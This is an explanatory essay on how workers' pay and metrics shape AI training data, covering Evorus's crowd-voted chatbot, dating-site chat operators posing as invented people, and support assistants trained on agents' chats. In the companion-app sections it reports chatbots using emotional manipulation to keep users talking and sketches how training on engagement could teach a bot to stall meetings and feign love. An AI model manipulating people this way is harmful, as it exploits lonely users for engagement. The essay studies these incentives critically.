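**Choosing a chatbot.** Evorus gave each chatbot a score for each new user message, made by multiplying two numbers. One measured how closely the message resembled earlier messages that the chatbot had answered successfully. The other was the chatbot's general success rate:

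(accepted replies + 24.9) / (user messages since the chatbot joined + 83)

The constants gave a new chatbot a starting rate of 30%, which changed slowly as evidence came in. If workers accepted 20 of its replies over the next 100 user messages, its rate would fall to about 25%. Evorus called the chatbot with the highest score and a random lower-ranked one, so that low-ranked chatbots still had a chance to raise their scores. In both numbers, a reply counted as a success if workers had voted for it, regardless of what the user thought of it.

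One of these chatbots, Chorus Bot, searched past Chorus conversations for the two user messages most similar to the new one, picked one of them at random and proposed the reply workers had given to it. Its database began with 3,814 user messages from May 2016 to March 2017, each paired with one to five replies that had passed without a downvote. The bot imitated workers by copying their replies directly, with no model in between, so their habits could carry over word for word.

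At least one such habit caused a problem. Workers often repeated what a user had just told them to confirm it, which is good practice in a live conversation. But when a worker repeated a home address, it went into the database, and Evorus could propose it in a conversation with someone else. Huang found a few replies that contained such personal information.

The vote bot was a classifier trained on Chorus votes from September 2016 to March 2017. The good examples were 1,682 messages that had been sent with at least one upvote and no downvotes. The bad examples were 674 messages that had failed with at least one downvote. The researchers excluded messages that had passed only because too few workers were present, as well as failed messages with no downvotes, since a good reply might have failed just because the conversation moved on.

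The vote bot was only slightly more precise than a program that approved every message. Of the messages it called good, workers had also judged 74% to be good, but 71% of all the examples were good to begin with. It recognized 98% of the good messages but only 13% of those that workers had voted down. Huang and colleagues suspect that its training data had too few downvotes, because Chorus encouraged upvotes by design. They therefore never let the bot vote against a message, and let it vote for one only when its confidence was at least 0.7. This raised its precision to 82%, though it would still have endorsed about 40% of the messages that workers had voted down.

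To choose that cutoff, the researchers estimated how many reward points the vote bot would save:

points saved = 600 × (share of good messages upvoted) − 889 × (share of bad messages upvoted)

The 600 is what a human would have earned for the same vote, 100 points for casting it and 500 for agreeing with the group. The 889 is the expected cost of a mistake. An extra vote for a bad message had a 69% chance of sending it to the user, and the system then had to pay 1,000 points to the author and, on average, about 285 to the workers who had voted for it. The published figures give a loss of about 180 points per message with no cutoff and a saving of about 90 with the cutoff at 0.7.

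The formula counts what a bad message costs in bonuses but not the harm it does to the user. If that harm were equivalent to 330 points per bad message, a third of what its author earned, the saving would disappear. In practice the risk was probably smaller, because the first version of Evorus also required at least one human upvote. The researchers also set the cutoff slightly above 0.65, the value that would have saved the most points.

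### What automation saved

Eighty people held 281 conversations with Evorus over about five months of 2017. From March to May it ran with four chatbots and the vote bot. The researchers then switched off all automation until late August for comparison. In September they tried a second version that learned which chatbot to call.

The main results compare the first two periods. Chatbots supplied 12.44% of the assistant's messages, human votes per message fell by 13.81%, and the cost per message fell by 32.76%, from 21.1 cents to 14.2 cents. The Evorus paper reports that chatbots sent 13.58 messages per conversation, which cannot be right if they supplied 12.44% of the total. Huang later attributed 13.58 messages to workers and 1.93 to chatbots.

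With these corrected figures, the saving looks smaller. Workers wrote 12.98 messages per conversation without automation and 13.58 with it, so the chatbots added messages rather than replacing the workers' own. At the reported costs per message, a conversation cost about $2.20 with automation and $2.74 without it, a saving of 20%. The saving per message is larger partly because the cost is divided by more messages. The two periods also had different users, who may have asked for different things.

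Filler Bot, the simplest chatbot in the first version, was the most successful. It ignored the conversation and proposed a random choice from 13 stock phrases that the researchers had picked from Chorus workers' messages. Workers accepted 42% of its proposals, compared with 33% for a chatbot that reused lines from television interviews and 31% for both Chorus Bot and Cleverbot, a commercial chatbot. One of the stock phrases was "Is there anything else I can help you with?", so the question that had annoyed users in 2016 became one of the assistant's automatic replies.

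Huang and colleagues suggest that people often find commonplace replies acceptable. The pay rule would also favor such replies if votes for chatbots' messages earned the usual points, because a stock phrase is quick to check and likely to pass. In the second version, a chatbot's message needed two human votes instead of one, and Chorus Bot moved into first place. The stricter rule seems to have changed which chatbot the software learned to prefer. But the second version also called chatbots much more often, and it covered only 39 conversations.

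### Who judged the conversations

Huang and colleagues concluded that automation had not made conversations worse. They had eight Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 54 conversations with chatbot messages and 46 without, on four five-point scales. Satisfaction and comfort were each 0.10 points higher with automation. Clarity was 0.30 lower (3.74 against 4.04) and responsiveness was 0.36 lower (3.52 against 3.88). The researchers called these results similar and reported no significance test. The results are also consistent with a real decline in how clearly and promptly the assistant answered.

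The choice of judges also matters because they came from the same marketplace as the people who had written and approved the replies, and the judges had not asked the questions themselves. A crowd worker reading a transcript can tell whether a restaurant suggestion is polite and relevant, but not whether the user enjoyed the meal.

In the second version, the researchers switched automation on for a random half of the conversations and asked users to rate their satisfaction at the end. This is a much better design than comparing different months. Of the thirteen people who answered, the four who had talked to the automated version gave it an average of 4.5 out of 5, and the nine who had talked only to the crowd gave an average of 4.0. With so few answers, the survey could have detected only a very large difference.

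### What the votes could teach about users

A worker who upvotes a message earns 100 points, and another 500 if the group accepts it. The reward therefore depends partly on predicting how the other workers will vote. If they vote for what helps the user, the best strategy is to do the same. But workers can earn just as much if they all vote for whatever looks acceptable at a glance.

Suppose someone proposes a restaurant that may have closed, and there is a 90% chance that the other workers will approve it anyway. A worker who upvotes it without checking can expect 550 points. A worker who spends two minutes looking it up and finds that it has closed can downvote it. The researchers did not publish any points for a downvote, and even if it earned the same 100 points as an upvote, the careful worker would get less for more work. This might be another reason Chorus had so few downvotes for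 the vote bot to learn from.

Still, the votes contained some information about what users needed. Workers read the user's messages, and most seem to have tried to help. While Evorus was running, they accepted 72% of one another's proposals but a much smaller share of the chatbots' proposals, which were often irrelevant. A system trained on those votes could learn to avoid obvious nonsense.

The vote bot may have learned more about workers than about replies. Huang examined which information was most closely associated with the workers' judgments. The top three items all concerned the record of the worker who proposed the message, such as the share of their earlier messages in the conversation that the others had accepted. This record is a reasonable clue, since a worker whose earlier messages were useful will probably write another useful one. But it is also circular, because it consists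 of earlier votes by the same group. Most of the other leading clues came from the words of the conversation.

Votes are least informative when all the workers misunderstand the user in the same way. One user asked Chorus about the weather in Georgia, meaning the country, and the workers gave the temperature in the American state. Another asked for the best tea shop in Oakland, meaning the Pittsburgh neighbourhood, and got a recommendation in California. If those first answers passed without a downvote, the training data would list them as good replies. Both users corrected the mistake in their next message, but Evorus did not use such corrections as labels.

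Chorus and Evorus relied on most workers recognizing the same good reply, but Huang acknowledges that they often don't when the topic is a matter of opinion. The researchers also kept only replies without downvotes as good examples, which favoured answers that nobody in the group minded. That probably suits a question about the weather, but on religion or which school to attend, it could lead the system to prefer bland answers, though nobody tested this.

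### The argument for paid oversight

The researchers' main defence was that paid workers protected quality. Huang and colleagues contrasted Evorus with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that some users taught to repeat offensive remarks. Evorus did not learn only by copying its users, and a worker had to approve each chatbot's message before it went out. The researchers saw nothing like Tay during their deployment. Huang made the same point in an announcement by Carnegie Mellon University.

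A chatbot could also be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because workers ignored or voted down most of its bad suggestions. When a bad message got through, they usually apologized. For example, when someone asked about the new iPhone, a chatbot replied, "There is no iPhone 7". Workers then listed more of the phone's features and admitted that some automatic replies made no sense.

The high number of messages also had advantages. Huang found that users often ignored a wrong answer because a correct one arrived next to it. In the lab study, Lasecki and colleagues had praised workers for mentioning things the user had not asked about, such as a half-price voucher for a restaurant. A worker who asks whether someone needs food on the way to a show may be trying to earn points or may be trying to help in the same way.

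This defence is strong against malicious users and faulty chatbots, but it works less well when the workers have the wrong incentives. As the system became better known, groups of workers began entering the same conversation and voting for one another's nonsense. In one case a user asked for something to do in Sunnyvale, California, and received messages such as "superr" and "ANY GAMES". Three of the four workers who replied were colluding, and the fourth reported them by email but could not outvote them. Their votes for one another would also have given each of them a good record, the kind of information that the vote bot relied on.

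Huang suggested checking workers' internet addresses, assigning them to conversations at random or hiring staff directly. Most of the workers Huang consulted opposed a button for reporting bad colleagues, because they expected spammers to use it against honest workers.

At least one worker also posed as a user. Starting a conversation made Chorus post new paid tasks, which the same person could accept and fill with spam. Huang discovered this when a blocked worker emailed a complaint from an address that also belonged to a regular user. Before building the database of old replies, the researchers removed the malicious workers and users they knew of.

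## Chat operators paid by the message to play companions

Some flirting and dating sites charge customers for messages to people who do not exist. A chat operator, often in Kenya, Nigeria or the Philippines, plays the invented person and earns a few cents per reply. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (2025), Michael Geoffrey Asia described doing this work at night from a single room in Nairobi and interviewed seven colleagues. He had trained for a career in air cargo. He took up chat work because his pay for labelling data at Sama did not cover his family's needs. He worked mainly for New Media Services, an Australian firm, and also for Texting Factory.

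A reporter had already taken a job at Texting Factory for *‘Please Acknowledge the Dick’* (2023), a joint investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and VICE World News. The team also interviewed operators who had worked for one or more of nine such companies.

Asia came to suspect that he had been standing in for AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or lover, and that his messages were training them. Both suspicions have since appeared as fact in many headlines.

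### Playing several people at once

Asia usually had three to five profiles on his dashboard at a time. On the same day he might play both Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student in California, and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man in Florida. Sometimes nobody told him a profile's race or gender, and he had to work them out from earlier messages. Several operators ran the same profile on different shifts, so he often took over a conversation that had been going on for days and had to continue it without the customer noticing the change. A code on each message identified the operator who had written it.

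Texting Factory gave its operators a constantly updated file on each customer's job, marital status and hobbies. As soon as an undercover reporter sent a message, that conversation vanished and another appeared, with a different character to play and five minutes to reply. The investigation found one man who had been talking for three years to the same character, played by several people.

The platform Asia worked for banned operators from sharing anything true about themselves, including their names and locations. Its rules also did not let him refuse or skip a conversation, however uncomfortable it made him. He had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before he could finish applying for the job, and his wife thought he was fixing servers.

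### Five cents a message

Asia earned $0.05 for each message that reached a minimum length. Recruiters tested whether applicants could type 40 words a minute. A live counter on the dashboard showed how many messages he had sent, and the company also set targets for message volume, response time, user engagement and continuity. Operators who fell behind could receive a warning, get less work or lose their jobs.

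At this rate, an operator who wants to earn $2 an hour has to send 40 messages, one every 90 seconds. Asia does not give the minimum length, but Texting Factory required 75 characters and told operators to aim for more than 150. At 40 words a minute, or about 200 characters, typing 75 characters takes 22 seconds and typing 150 takes 45. That leaves 45 to 68 seconds to read the earlier conversation, remember which persona to play and think of a reply. To earn $4 an hour, an operator would have 45 seconds per message, and typing 150 characters would take all of it.

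A rate of $2 an hour seems realistic given other figures. New Media Services' *Chat Support* (2025), an ad for full-time work in the Philippines, offers 10,000 to 20,000 pesos a month, or roughly $1 to $2 an hour. It asks for a typing speed of 45 words a minute and sets "daily and weekly targets for chat interactions". According to the BBC's *The fake sex chats fuelled by an elaborate scam*, a company called LMS offered Nigerian recruits up to $355 a month for sending at least 500 messages a day, or about one every 58 seconds over an eight-hour day.

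Customers paid far more than operators received. Texting Factory's undercover operator earned €7.85 for 130 messages, about 6 cents each, while a customer paid more than $1 for every message he sent. One customer said he had spent over $1,000. If that bought a thousand messages and each got one reply, the operators would have earned about $60 in total at that rate.

Texting Factory's quality checks mainly covered the writing. Every message had to be original, with perfect spelling and grammar, and operators who made errors or copied and pasted could lose pay or be suspended.

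### Why longer conversations pay

Payment by the message, on its own, gives an operator little reason to prolong any particular conversation. At Texting Factory, another customer appeared as soon as the operator pressed "send", so an operator who lost one customer could earn the same 6 cents from the next. The rate mainly rewards speed. An operator with only a few open chats, as Asia sometimes had, has more to lose when a customer stops replying.

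The other measures gave operators a stronger reason to keep each customer writing. Texting Factory scored operators on how well they got customers to reply, and told them to end every message with a question. New Media Services tracked engagement and continuity. An operator who let conversations end could therefore lose work despite sending many messages.

A small change in the reply rate makes a large difference to the company. Suppose a customer answers each message with probability r, and leaves for good the first time he doesn't answer. The expected number of further messages he pays for is

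r / (1 − r)

If a customer has a 90% chance of replying to each message, and the chat ends the first time he doesn't, he will send 9 replies on average. At 95%, he will send 19. A closing question that raises the rate from 90% to 95% would therefore more than double what the company can expect to earn from him.

None of the known targets measured whether the customer was better off. Suppose a widower mentions that he might try a bridge club on Thursdays. An operator could encourage him to go, and he might make friends there and stop writing. Or the operator could write that Thursdays would be lonely without him and ask what he would like to do together instead. The operator earns 5 cents for either message, but the second is more likely to get an answer. Chorus paid its workers something for waiting while a user was silent, but neither Asia nor the Bureau describes such pay for chat operators.

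Texting Factory's measures already captured what the company wanted quite well, so making them more accurate would not have helped the customer. The company's training materials told operators to keep his "interest, curiosity and hope alive" so that he would buy more credits.

The clearest conflict was over meeting in person. Many customers wanted to meet or at least talk by phone, and operators had to put them off without ending their hopes, using excuses such as a dentist's appointment or a phone in the repair shop. Other workers, called "pokers", sent opening messages that suggested meeting, and operators then had to avoid the meeting. When an 83-year-old man insisted on a phone call, the undercover reporter, playing a 26-year-old woman, claimed to have had bad experiences after giving out her number too early.

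However, a longer conversation is not always worse for the customer, and much depends on what the customer knew. Some people may want company or a fantasy, know that the character is invented and be happy to pay. An operator who keeps the conversation going is then doing what they want.

### What operators thought they were doing

Althea, an operator in the Philippines whose name the reporters changed, thought most customers were lonely and paid for someone to listen. She said the older ones wanted conversation more than sex, and that some lived in British retirement homes where their families no longer visited. Angelo, who had worked for four platforms, said he would tell customers who seemed to be considering suicide, "I care for you, don't do it." Texting Factory trained operators not to engage in conversations about suicide. Cloudworkers, a similar company, told its operators to move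 such conversations to a "panic room" for team leaders. The reporters found no sign of support for the operators.

Asia felt that he was taking vulnerable people's money, trust and hope and "giving them nothing real in return". He helped run services at his church and felt guilty whenever he went there after a shift. One colleague told him the job had damaged her morals and her church work. Another had come to believe love was fake, and his partner left him and took their two-year-old son.

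These accounts do not show how common such guilt is. Asia interviewed only seven colleagues and is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for workers like them. Some operators who spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism were more matter-of-fact. Paula, also in the Philippines, stopped because she had to work about ten hours a day to earn a decent amount, but she said the job was good part-time.

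### The companies' defence

In its training materials, Texting Factory "assumed" that customers knew the characters were fictitious, because every customer had to click through a disclaimer. The sites described their messaging as entertainment. If customers had understood this, the operators' messages would have been closer to a performance than to deception.

But the same materials told operators never to reveal that they were paid to chat. They were to tell a customer that they were just there to chat and could not meet, but only if the customer asked "specifically and directly" whether the character was real. When the reporters posed as a customer and asked, the character still promised that she was who she said she was. Most customers appeared to believe they were talking to real women.

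Texting Factory and Cloudworkers did not respond to the reporters. In its ad, New Media Services promises subscribers a "personalized and fun experience" and does not mention invented identities. When the BBC asked a Mr Rose, based in Suriname, about the Nigerian operation, he said he was doing nothing illegal.

Social Discovery Group, which runs Dating.com, AmoLatina and dozens of other dating sites, gave the fullest denial. It told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) that it does not employ chat operators or models, "directly or indirectly", and that it bans profiles run by third parties. It acknowledged hiring marketing partners to find non-paying members, translate for them and help maintain their profiles.

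Several people contradicted this account. A former contractor who used the name Robert Wilson said he had earned $400 a month overseeing a team of operators. He published videos of a control panel and explained that it calculated operators' earnings from how often they communicated with paying users. Social Discovery Group replied that he had never been an employee, that it had cut ties with him over misconduct, and that he had threatened a disinformation campaign when he wanted more money. A Colombian model told ICIJ that recruiters had paid for her pictures and that other people handled all the conversations.

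AmoLatina's published rules also look like job targets. Non-paying members must spend at least eight hours a week online and answer 60% of chats within ten minutes. A customer in Cyprus remarked that people casually looking for relationships don't behave this way. She said she had spent $61,141 on conversations with three men's profiles.

Social Discovery Group's *Companion*, a job ad on a Kenyan website, seeks "Companions - chat operators" to make users feel less lonely. The ad suggests that the company employs chat operators, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. It does not ask the operators to pose as other people, so it is not evidence of fake profiles.

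### Did users think they were talking to an AI?

There is strong evidence that operators posed as people who did not exist. The undercover reporter did so for several shifts, the training materials required it, and operators in several countries described doing the same. There is much less evidence that users thought these operators were AI.

Users sometimes asked Asia whether he was real, or tested him with questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. After reading about AI companions, he wondered whether these users had paid for an artificial girlfriend or boyfriend that he was secretly playing. He never found out which sites they were using or what they saw on their screens.

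If anything, the users' questions about whether they were talking to a bot suggest that they hoped to have met a real person. Someone who had knowingly subscribed to an AI companion would have little reason to ask. In a summary of his report *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Asia (2025) describes the users as people "who believe they're forming genuine connections". Texting Factory's customers kept asking to meet, and the women interviewed by ICIJ thought they were in relationships with real people.

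Some site may still have sold Asia's replies as the work of an AI. Researchers could check by subscribing to companion apps, sending each an unusual phrase and asking operators whether they saw it.

News coverage has mostly left out this uncertainty. Wilkins, in *AI "Companion Bots" Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, wrote that users confided in Asia while "falsely believing they were talking to an unfeeling AI chatbot". L'Indipendente titled its 2025 article *Quando la fidanzatina IA si basa sui lavoratori kenioti sottopagati* ("When the AI girlfriend relies on underpaid Kenyan workers"). Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, called Asia "the human labor behind AI sex bots" after interviewing him in Nairobi. The confusion comes partly from Asia's own preface, where he says he was "tasked with impersonating and training AI companions". Later in the report he treats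 both the impersonation and the training as open questions.

The opposite deception, in which software poses as a person, is better documented. El Khyat (2026) reported in *AI has officially entered the dating scam business* that security researchers had found a network of paid dating apps with AI-generated personas. ICIJ also describes ChatOS, a browser extension that chat operators can use to send invitations to customers automatically. Social Discovery Group says it bans such software on its sites.

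### Did the conversations train companion chatbots?

Asia suspected they did because the platform recorded every message and tracked how fast he replied and which words kept users engaged. But a company needs most of these records anyway to pay operators by the message and to let one operator take over from another.

Asia's platform also tested operators occasionally to check that they were not bots. He once responded by insisting that he was a real woman, forgetting that the test was whether he was human. A company collecting training data would want original text written by people, but so would a company afraid of losing customers to stale or robotic replies. That fear is probably also why Texting Factory banned copying and pasting.

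The records would be useful for training. They pair each situation with a reply that a chatbot could be trained to imitate, and they show whether the customer answered. A developer could train a reward model to predict which messages get answers, then train a chatbot to write messages that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot would learn to ask questions, postpone meetings and declare its love. It would learn little about the operators' own preferences, since Asia, a straight married man, played whatever character the profile required.

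No public evidence shows that anyone has done this with the records from New Media Services or Texting Factory. But the description of Understood's podcast episode *Behind the Bot* (2026) includes Asia among the workers who teach AI to "simulate intimacy".

The closest evidence from 2026 concerns Social Discovery Group, which has no known link to Asia's employers. Its ad for a chat operator lists duties such as monitoring conversations for more than eight hours a day, occasionally replying "on behalf of companions", and evaluating the replies of a program called Copilot. Jobgether's *Chat Operator* (2026), posted in June for an unnamed employer, has nearly the same list and describes the work as "helping refine AI-generated responses". Some operators therefore judge the software that writes to customers. Their reports might become training data, or engineers might just use them to fix faults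 by hand.

The company also trains chat models, but apparently on material written for that purpose. Social Discovery Group's *Lead AI Trainer / Prompt Evaluator* describes a job checking datasets "produced by the content team" and comparing models' answers side by side. It does not mention old conversations between operators and customers. Other companies could easily have such conversations and a use for them. For example, Dating Pro's *Chat Operator Dating Site* offers site owners a "Companion System" that combines human operators with AI assistants.

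Companion-app companies have not settled the question either. In *Replika*, its review of the well-known companion app of that name, the Mozilla Foundation could not tell from the privacy policy how much of users' personal chats went into training the models. Even a clear answer would have covered only users' chats with the bot, not any conversations the company might have bought elsewhere.

Small companion apps can be built without chat operators' records. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, which Noé Campo built alone in three weeks, and OpenCharacter, whose users could use their own AI models. A larger company could still have trained on such records, or some could have ended up in an existing model's training data.

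These apps also show why a chatbot that behaves like a paid operator need not have learned from one. If a Seewa user hasn't replied for several days, the app emails them a message such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Texting Factory had "trigger" messages for the same purpose. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that 37.4% of the apps' responses used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Developers of companion apps have the same financial reason as Texting Factory to keep people talking, so they could arrive at the same tactics independently. More convincing evidence that a chatbot had learned from operators would be a contract for the sale of their conversations, testimony from an engineer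 who had trained a model on those conversations, or a chatbot that repeated distinctive operator messages word for word.

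## Customer-support AI trained on agents' conversations

Texting Factory scored its operators on keeping customers writing. By contrast, companies usually push support agents to keep conversations short and solve many problems per hour. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025), studied software trained on such agents' work. The software followed live chats at a large business-software company and suggested replies to the agents. The AI was hidden from customers, who saw only the agent. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

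Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses with problems such as error messages and failed logins, according to GBH's *This company adopted AI. Here's what happened to its human workers* (2023). A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. The company began using the assistant in late 2020, hoping to train new agents faster in a job that many people soon leave.

### How the agents' metrics defined a good reply

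The assistant's developer further trained an OpenAI language model on the company's old chats. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) report that there were millions of examples, including both successful and unsuccessful conversations. *Generative AI at Work* explains that the developer had labels for whether the agent resolved the problem, how long the chat took, and whether the agent counted as a top performer. The developer then looked for patterns of wording that predicted resolution and handling time.

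The resolution label comes closest to what the customer wanted. The duration label is average handling time applied to a single chat. The top-performer label is the least direct, because it gives an agent's careless replies the same credit as the good ones. It also reflects whatever the ranking rewards, so if a company ranks its agents partly on speed, speed enters the training data through both this label and the duration label.

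Customers' opinions also played some part. GBH reported that the company tracked which chats left customers satisfied and that the system learned from highly rated ones. The suggestions were also meant to help agents show empathy towards frustrated customers, according to Stanford HAI's *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work?* (2023).

In this case, the developer deliberately built operator metrics into the model as its definition of quality. Whether this hurt customers depends on how well the metrics matched what customers needed. With Facebook's M and the dating sites, one can only guess whether operator metrics reached a trained model.

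### What changed for agents

The company introduced the assistant in phases, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first. The published paper covers 5,172 agents. About 1,300 of them had access, according to Brynjolfsson and Li's account of an earlier version with almost the same sample.

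Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the published paper. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

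There is good evidence that the model passed on the habits of strong agents. Low-skilled agents who used it began to write more like high-skilled ones. They also seem to have learned from it, because during its outages, regular users still did better than agents who had never had it.

The gains were largest for relatively rare problems, like those M could not solve, probably because a problem that one agent rarely sees can still be common across the company. If an error turns up once in 2,000 chats and an agent handles 15 chats a day, that agent will see it about once every six months. A thousand such agents will see it seven or eight times a day in total, which soon adds up to a useful set of examples.

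### What changed for customers

Most of the productivity gain came from speed. Eastwood's *Workers with less experience gain the most from generative AI* reports that in the 2023 version of the study, chats took 35 minutes with the assistant and 40 without it. That difference alone would let an agent handle 14% more chats, which matches the average gain in that version.

The share of chats that ended in a resolution rose only a little. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, write that the published paper found little average change in resolution rates or customer satisfaction. GBH's 2023 report that customers gave higher ratings probably overstated the result.

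Customers' messages to agents became friendlier, and requests to speak to a manager fell by 25%, according to the 2023 version of the paper. Customers usually ask for a manager when a conversation is going badly, so the drop is a reasonable sign that more conversations went well. But a sympathetic agent can calm someone whose software is still broken. Li told Eastwood that the model seemed to change how agents responded, "leaving the customer thinking the situation has been resolved," which could describe either case.

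On this evidence, agents' and customers' interests largely agreed. Someone who can't log in wants a correct answer quickly, and so does an agent whose score depends on resolutions per hour. Customers saved about five minutes per chat with no sign of a worse outcome on average. The main gap is the lack of a separate count of customers who came back later with the same problem. Nobody trained a second assistant without the duration label, so we can't tell how much of the time saved came from rewarding short chats and how much came from knowing the answer.

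### When a short chat means a solved problem

The worry about average handling time is that agents can lower it by getting rid of customers. Consider two agents whose customers write again whenever the first answer fails, with the same chance of success each time. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per chat | 10 | 6 |
| Share of chats that solve the problem | 90% | 50% |
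| Chats closed per hour | 6 | 10 |
| Problems solved per hour | 5.4 | 5 |
| Customer's chat time per solved problem | 11.1 minutes | 12 minutes |

The hasty agent looks much better on handling time and on chats closed, and slightly worse on problems solved. If a chat takes T minutes and solves the problem with probability p, the customer spends T / p minutes chatting on average. A shorter chat therefore saves the customer time as long as p falls by a smaller percentage than T does. In practice customers do worse than this, because writing again also means waiting again and explaining the problem to somebody new.

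Rewarding agents for problems solved per hour encourages them to work quickly without being hasty, provided the company honestly records which problems were solved. If it counts every closed chat as resolved, the hasty agent is credited with 10 solved problems per hour and the more careful agent with 6. A model trained on those records will learn to close chats whether or not the customer's problem is solved.

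Ni and colleagues ran a better test at Alibaba, because they could see which customers came back. Alibaba had trained an assistant on service chats and order details to diagnose problems with returns, refunds and deliveries and suggest solutions. In January 2024 it gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents, chosen at random, for four weeks. Agents with access finished chats 1.1% faster. Their customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied raters fell by 1.2 percentage points. These effects are small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats.

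About 38% of customers returned with the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not change that share. Its estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points.

This rules out hasty agents as an explanation. Because 38% of chats lead to another, a 1.1% cut in chat length would save customers time unless that share rose by about 0.7 points, and a rise that large is outside the margin of error. Customers therefore probably saved time, though only about eight seconds per problem.

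The company's rules may explain why the assistant improved ratings without solving more problems. Alibaba's procedures limit what an agent is authorized to do, and they did not change during the experiment. An agent who cannot approve a refund can refuse it faster and more kindly, but the customer may still return the next day. Neither a better operator nor a better handling-time target would change what the company allows.

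The Alibaba result also shows that the choice of label affects what a model learns. Training the company's next model on ratings would reinforce the first assistant's manner, whereas training it on return visits would not. Only about 15% of chats receive ratings, but Alibaba can check every customer for a return visit.

### Learning from the best agents

In the Alibaba experiment, access to the assistant worsened results for the agents who had previously earned the highest ratings. Ratings for the top fifth fell by 0.28 points, and the share of their customers who returned within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ratings for the bottom fifth rose by 0.81 points, with no significant change in the share of customers who returned.

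The rating changes may be overstated. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks, and agents who have had an unlucky month tend to recover without help. The bottom group's average rose from 2.18 to 2.98 with the assistant. The estimated effect is almost exactly as large, which implies that similar agents without the assistant barely recovered. Agents who have had a lucky month likewise tend to fall back, which would exaggerate the decline in the top group. But *Generative AI at Work* also found a small loss of quality among the most skilled agents, in a different country and a different kind of support, so the decline is probably at least partly real.

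Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how the best agents divided their attention. Agents at Alibaba handle between two and three chats at once. When top agents used the assistant in a chat, they replied more slowly in the later stages of that chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. There is also suggestive evidence that they spent more time away in other chats. Average handling time would not have revealed the problem, because the length of these agents' chats did not change significantly.

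Brynjolfsson gave Stanford HAI a simpler reason why the best agents gain so little. He said the suggestions capture knowledge these agents already have, since the model learned it from people like them.

That creates a problem for later versions of the model. In the American study, top agents followed the suggestions more and more over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Future models may be less effective at solving new problems "with fewer original contributions from the most skilled workers", according to a passage of the paper quoted by Wladawsky-Berger. If a software update introduces an error that no old chat covers, somebody has to work out the fix before any model can learn it. A top agent who accepts the assistant's nearest guess instead adds a poor example to the training data, and the top-performer label marks it as good.

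Paying agents for resolutions per hour makes this worse. If an agent spends an hour finding a fix that the assistant then passes on to 500 other customers, the company credits the agent with only one resolution for that hour. This is the multitask problem again, because nobody measures the agent's contribution to the training data. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing to the model, and Brynjolfsson raised with GBH the question of whether top performers should earn more now that their answers help every customer. The study had no wage data, so it does not show whether they earned more.

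### Asking agents to judge the drafts

In a trial described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Airbnb made training the AI an explicit part of the job for 40 support agents. The agents saw two draft replies to a customer's message. They marked which was better and by how much, said whether they would use it and why, rated the documents behind it, and noted any missing information. They did this for about eleven cases a day, on a channel where customers expect an answer within hours. Airbnb used the judgments from more than 5,000 cases to retrain the software that finds documents and the model that writes replies. Updating the models took weeks, compared with three months under the older method.

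Agents' stated preferences were an imperfect guide. When the company trained the writing model only on drafts that agents had called clearly better, its helpfulness score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, but it cited the right documents less often. When the company kept only those preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.72, but citations became more accurate than before. This may be because agents take more care over replies that customers will receive, or because the second filter removed more bad examples.

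Zhao and colleagues' results do not show whether guests and hosts got their problems solved. The researchers checked whether agents' judgments were consistent with what the agents then wrote to the customer, and scored helpfulness partly with a model trained on preferences and partly with criteria set by the business. The retrained model's drafts won 60% of comparisons against the old model's, and agents adopted more of them. But an agent in a hurry could prefer a draft because it ends the conversation.

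### A support bot that no longer needs the agent

T-Tech used support agents' old replies to train a bot that answers customers itself. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, T-Tech researchers Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) first checked whether those replies were suitable for training. They split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared each claim with the documents and customer records available to the bot. About a quarter of the claims were not fully supported.

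The agents' original statements may have been correct. About half of the unsupported claims concerned customer records that the bot lacked or had only in part. An agent who can see an account may truthfully write, "Your bonus will arrive on Friday." A bot trained to imitate that reply without access to the account learns to make the same promise to customers who won't receive a bonus. In such cases, training on operators' work goes wrong even though the operators did their job well, and changing their pay would not fix the problem.

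T-Tech therefore scored the bot's answers during training with a formula whose core was

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p is the share of the bot's claims that its own evidence supports, and c is the share of the agent's verified claims that it covers, adjusted for whether the answer meets the customer's need. An answer that is fully supported but covers nothing the agent said still earns 0.3. One that covers everything but is half invented earns 0.5. The full version added a bonus for looking things up and penalties for breaking service rules.

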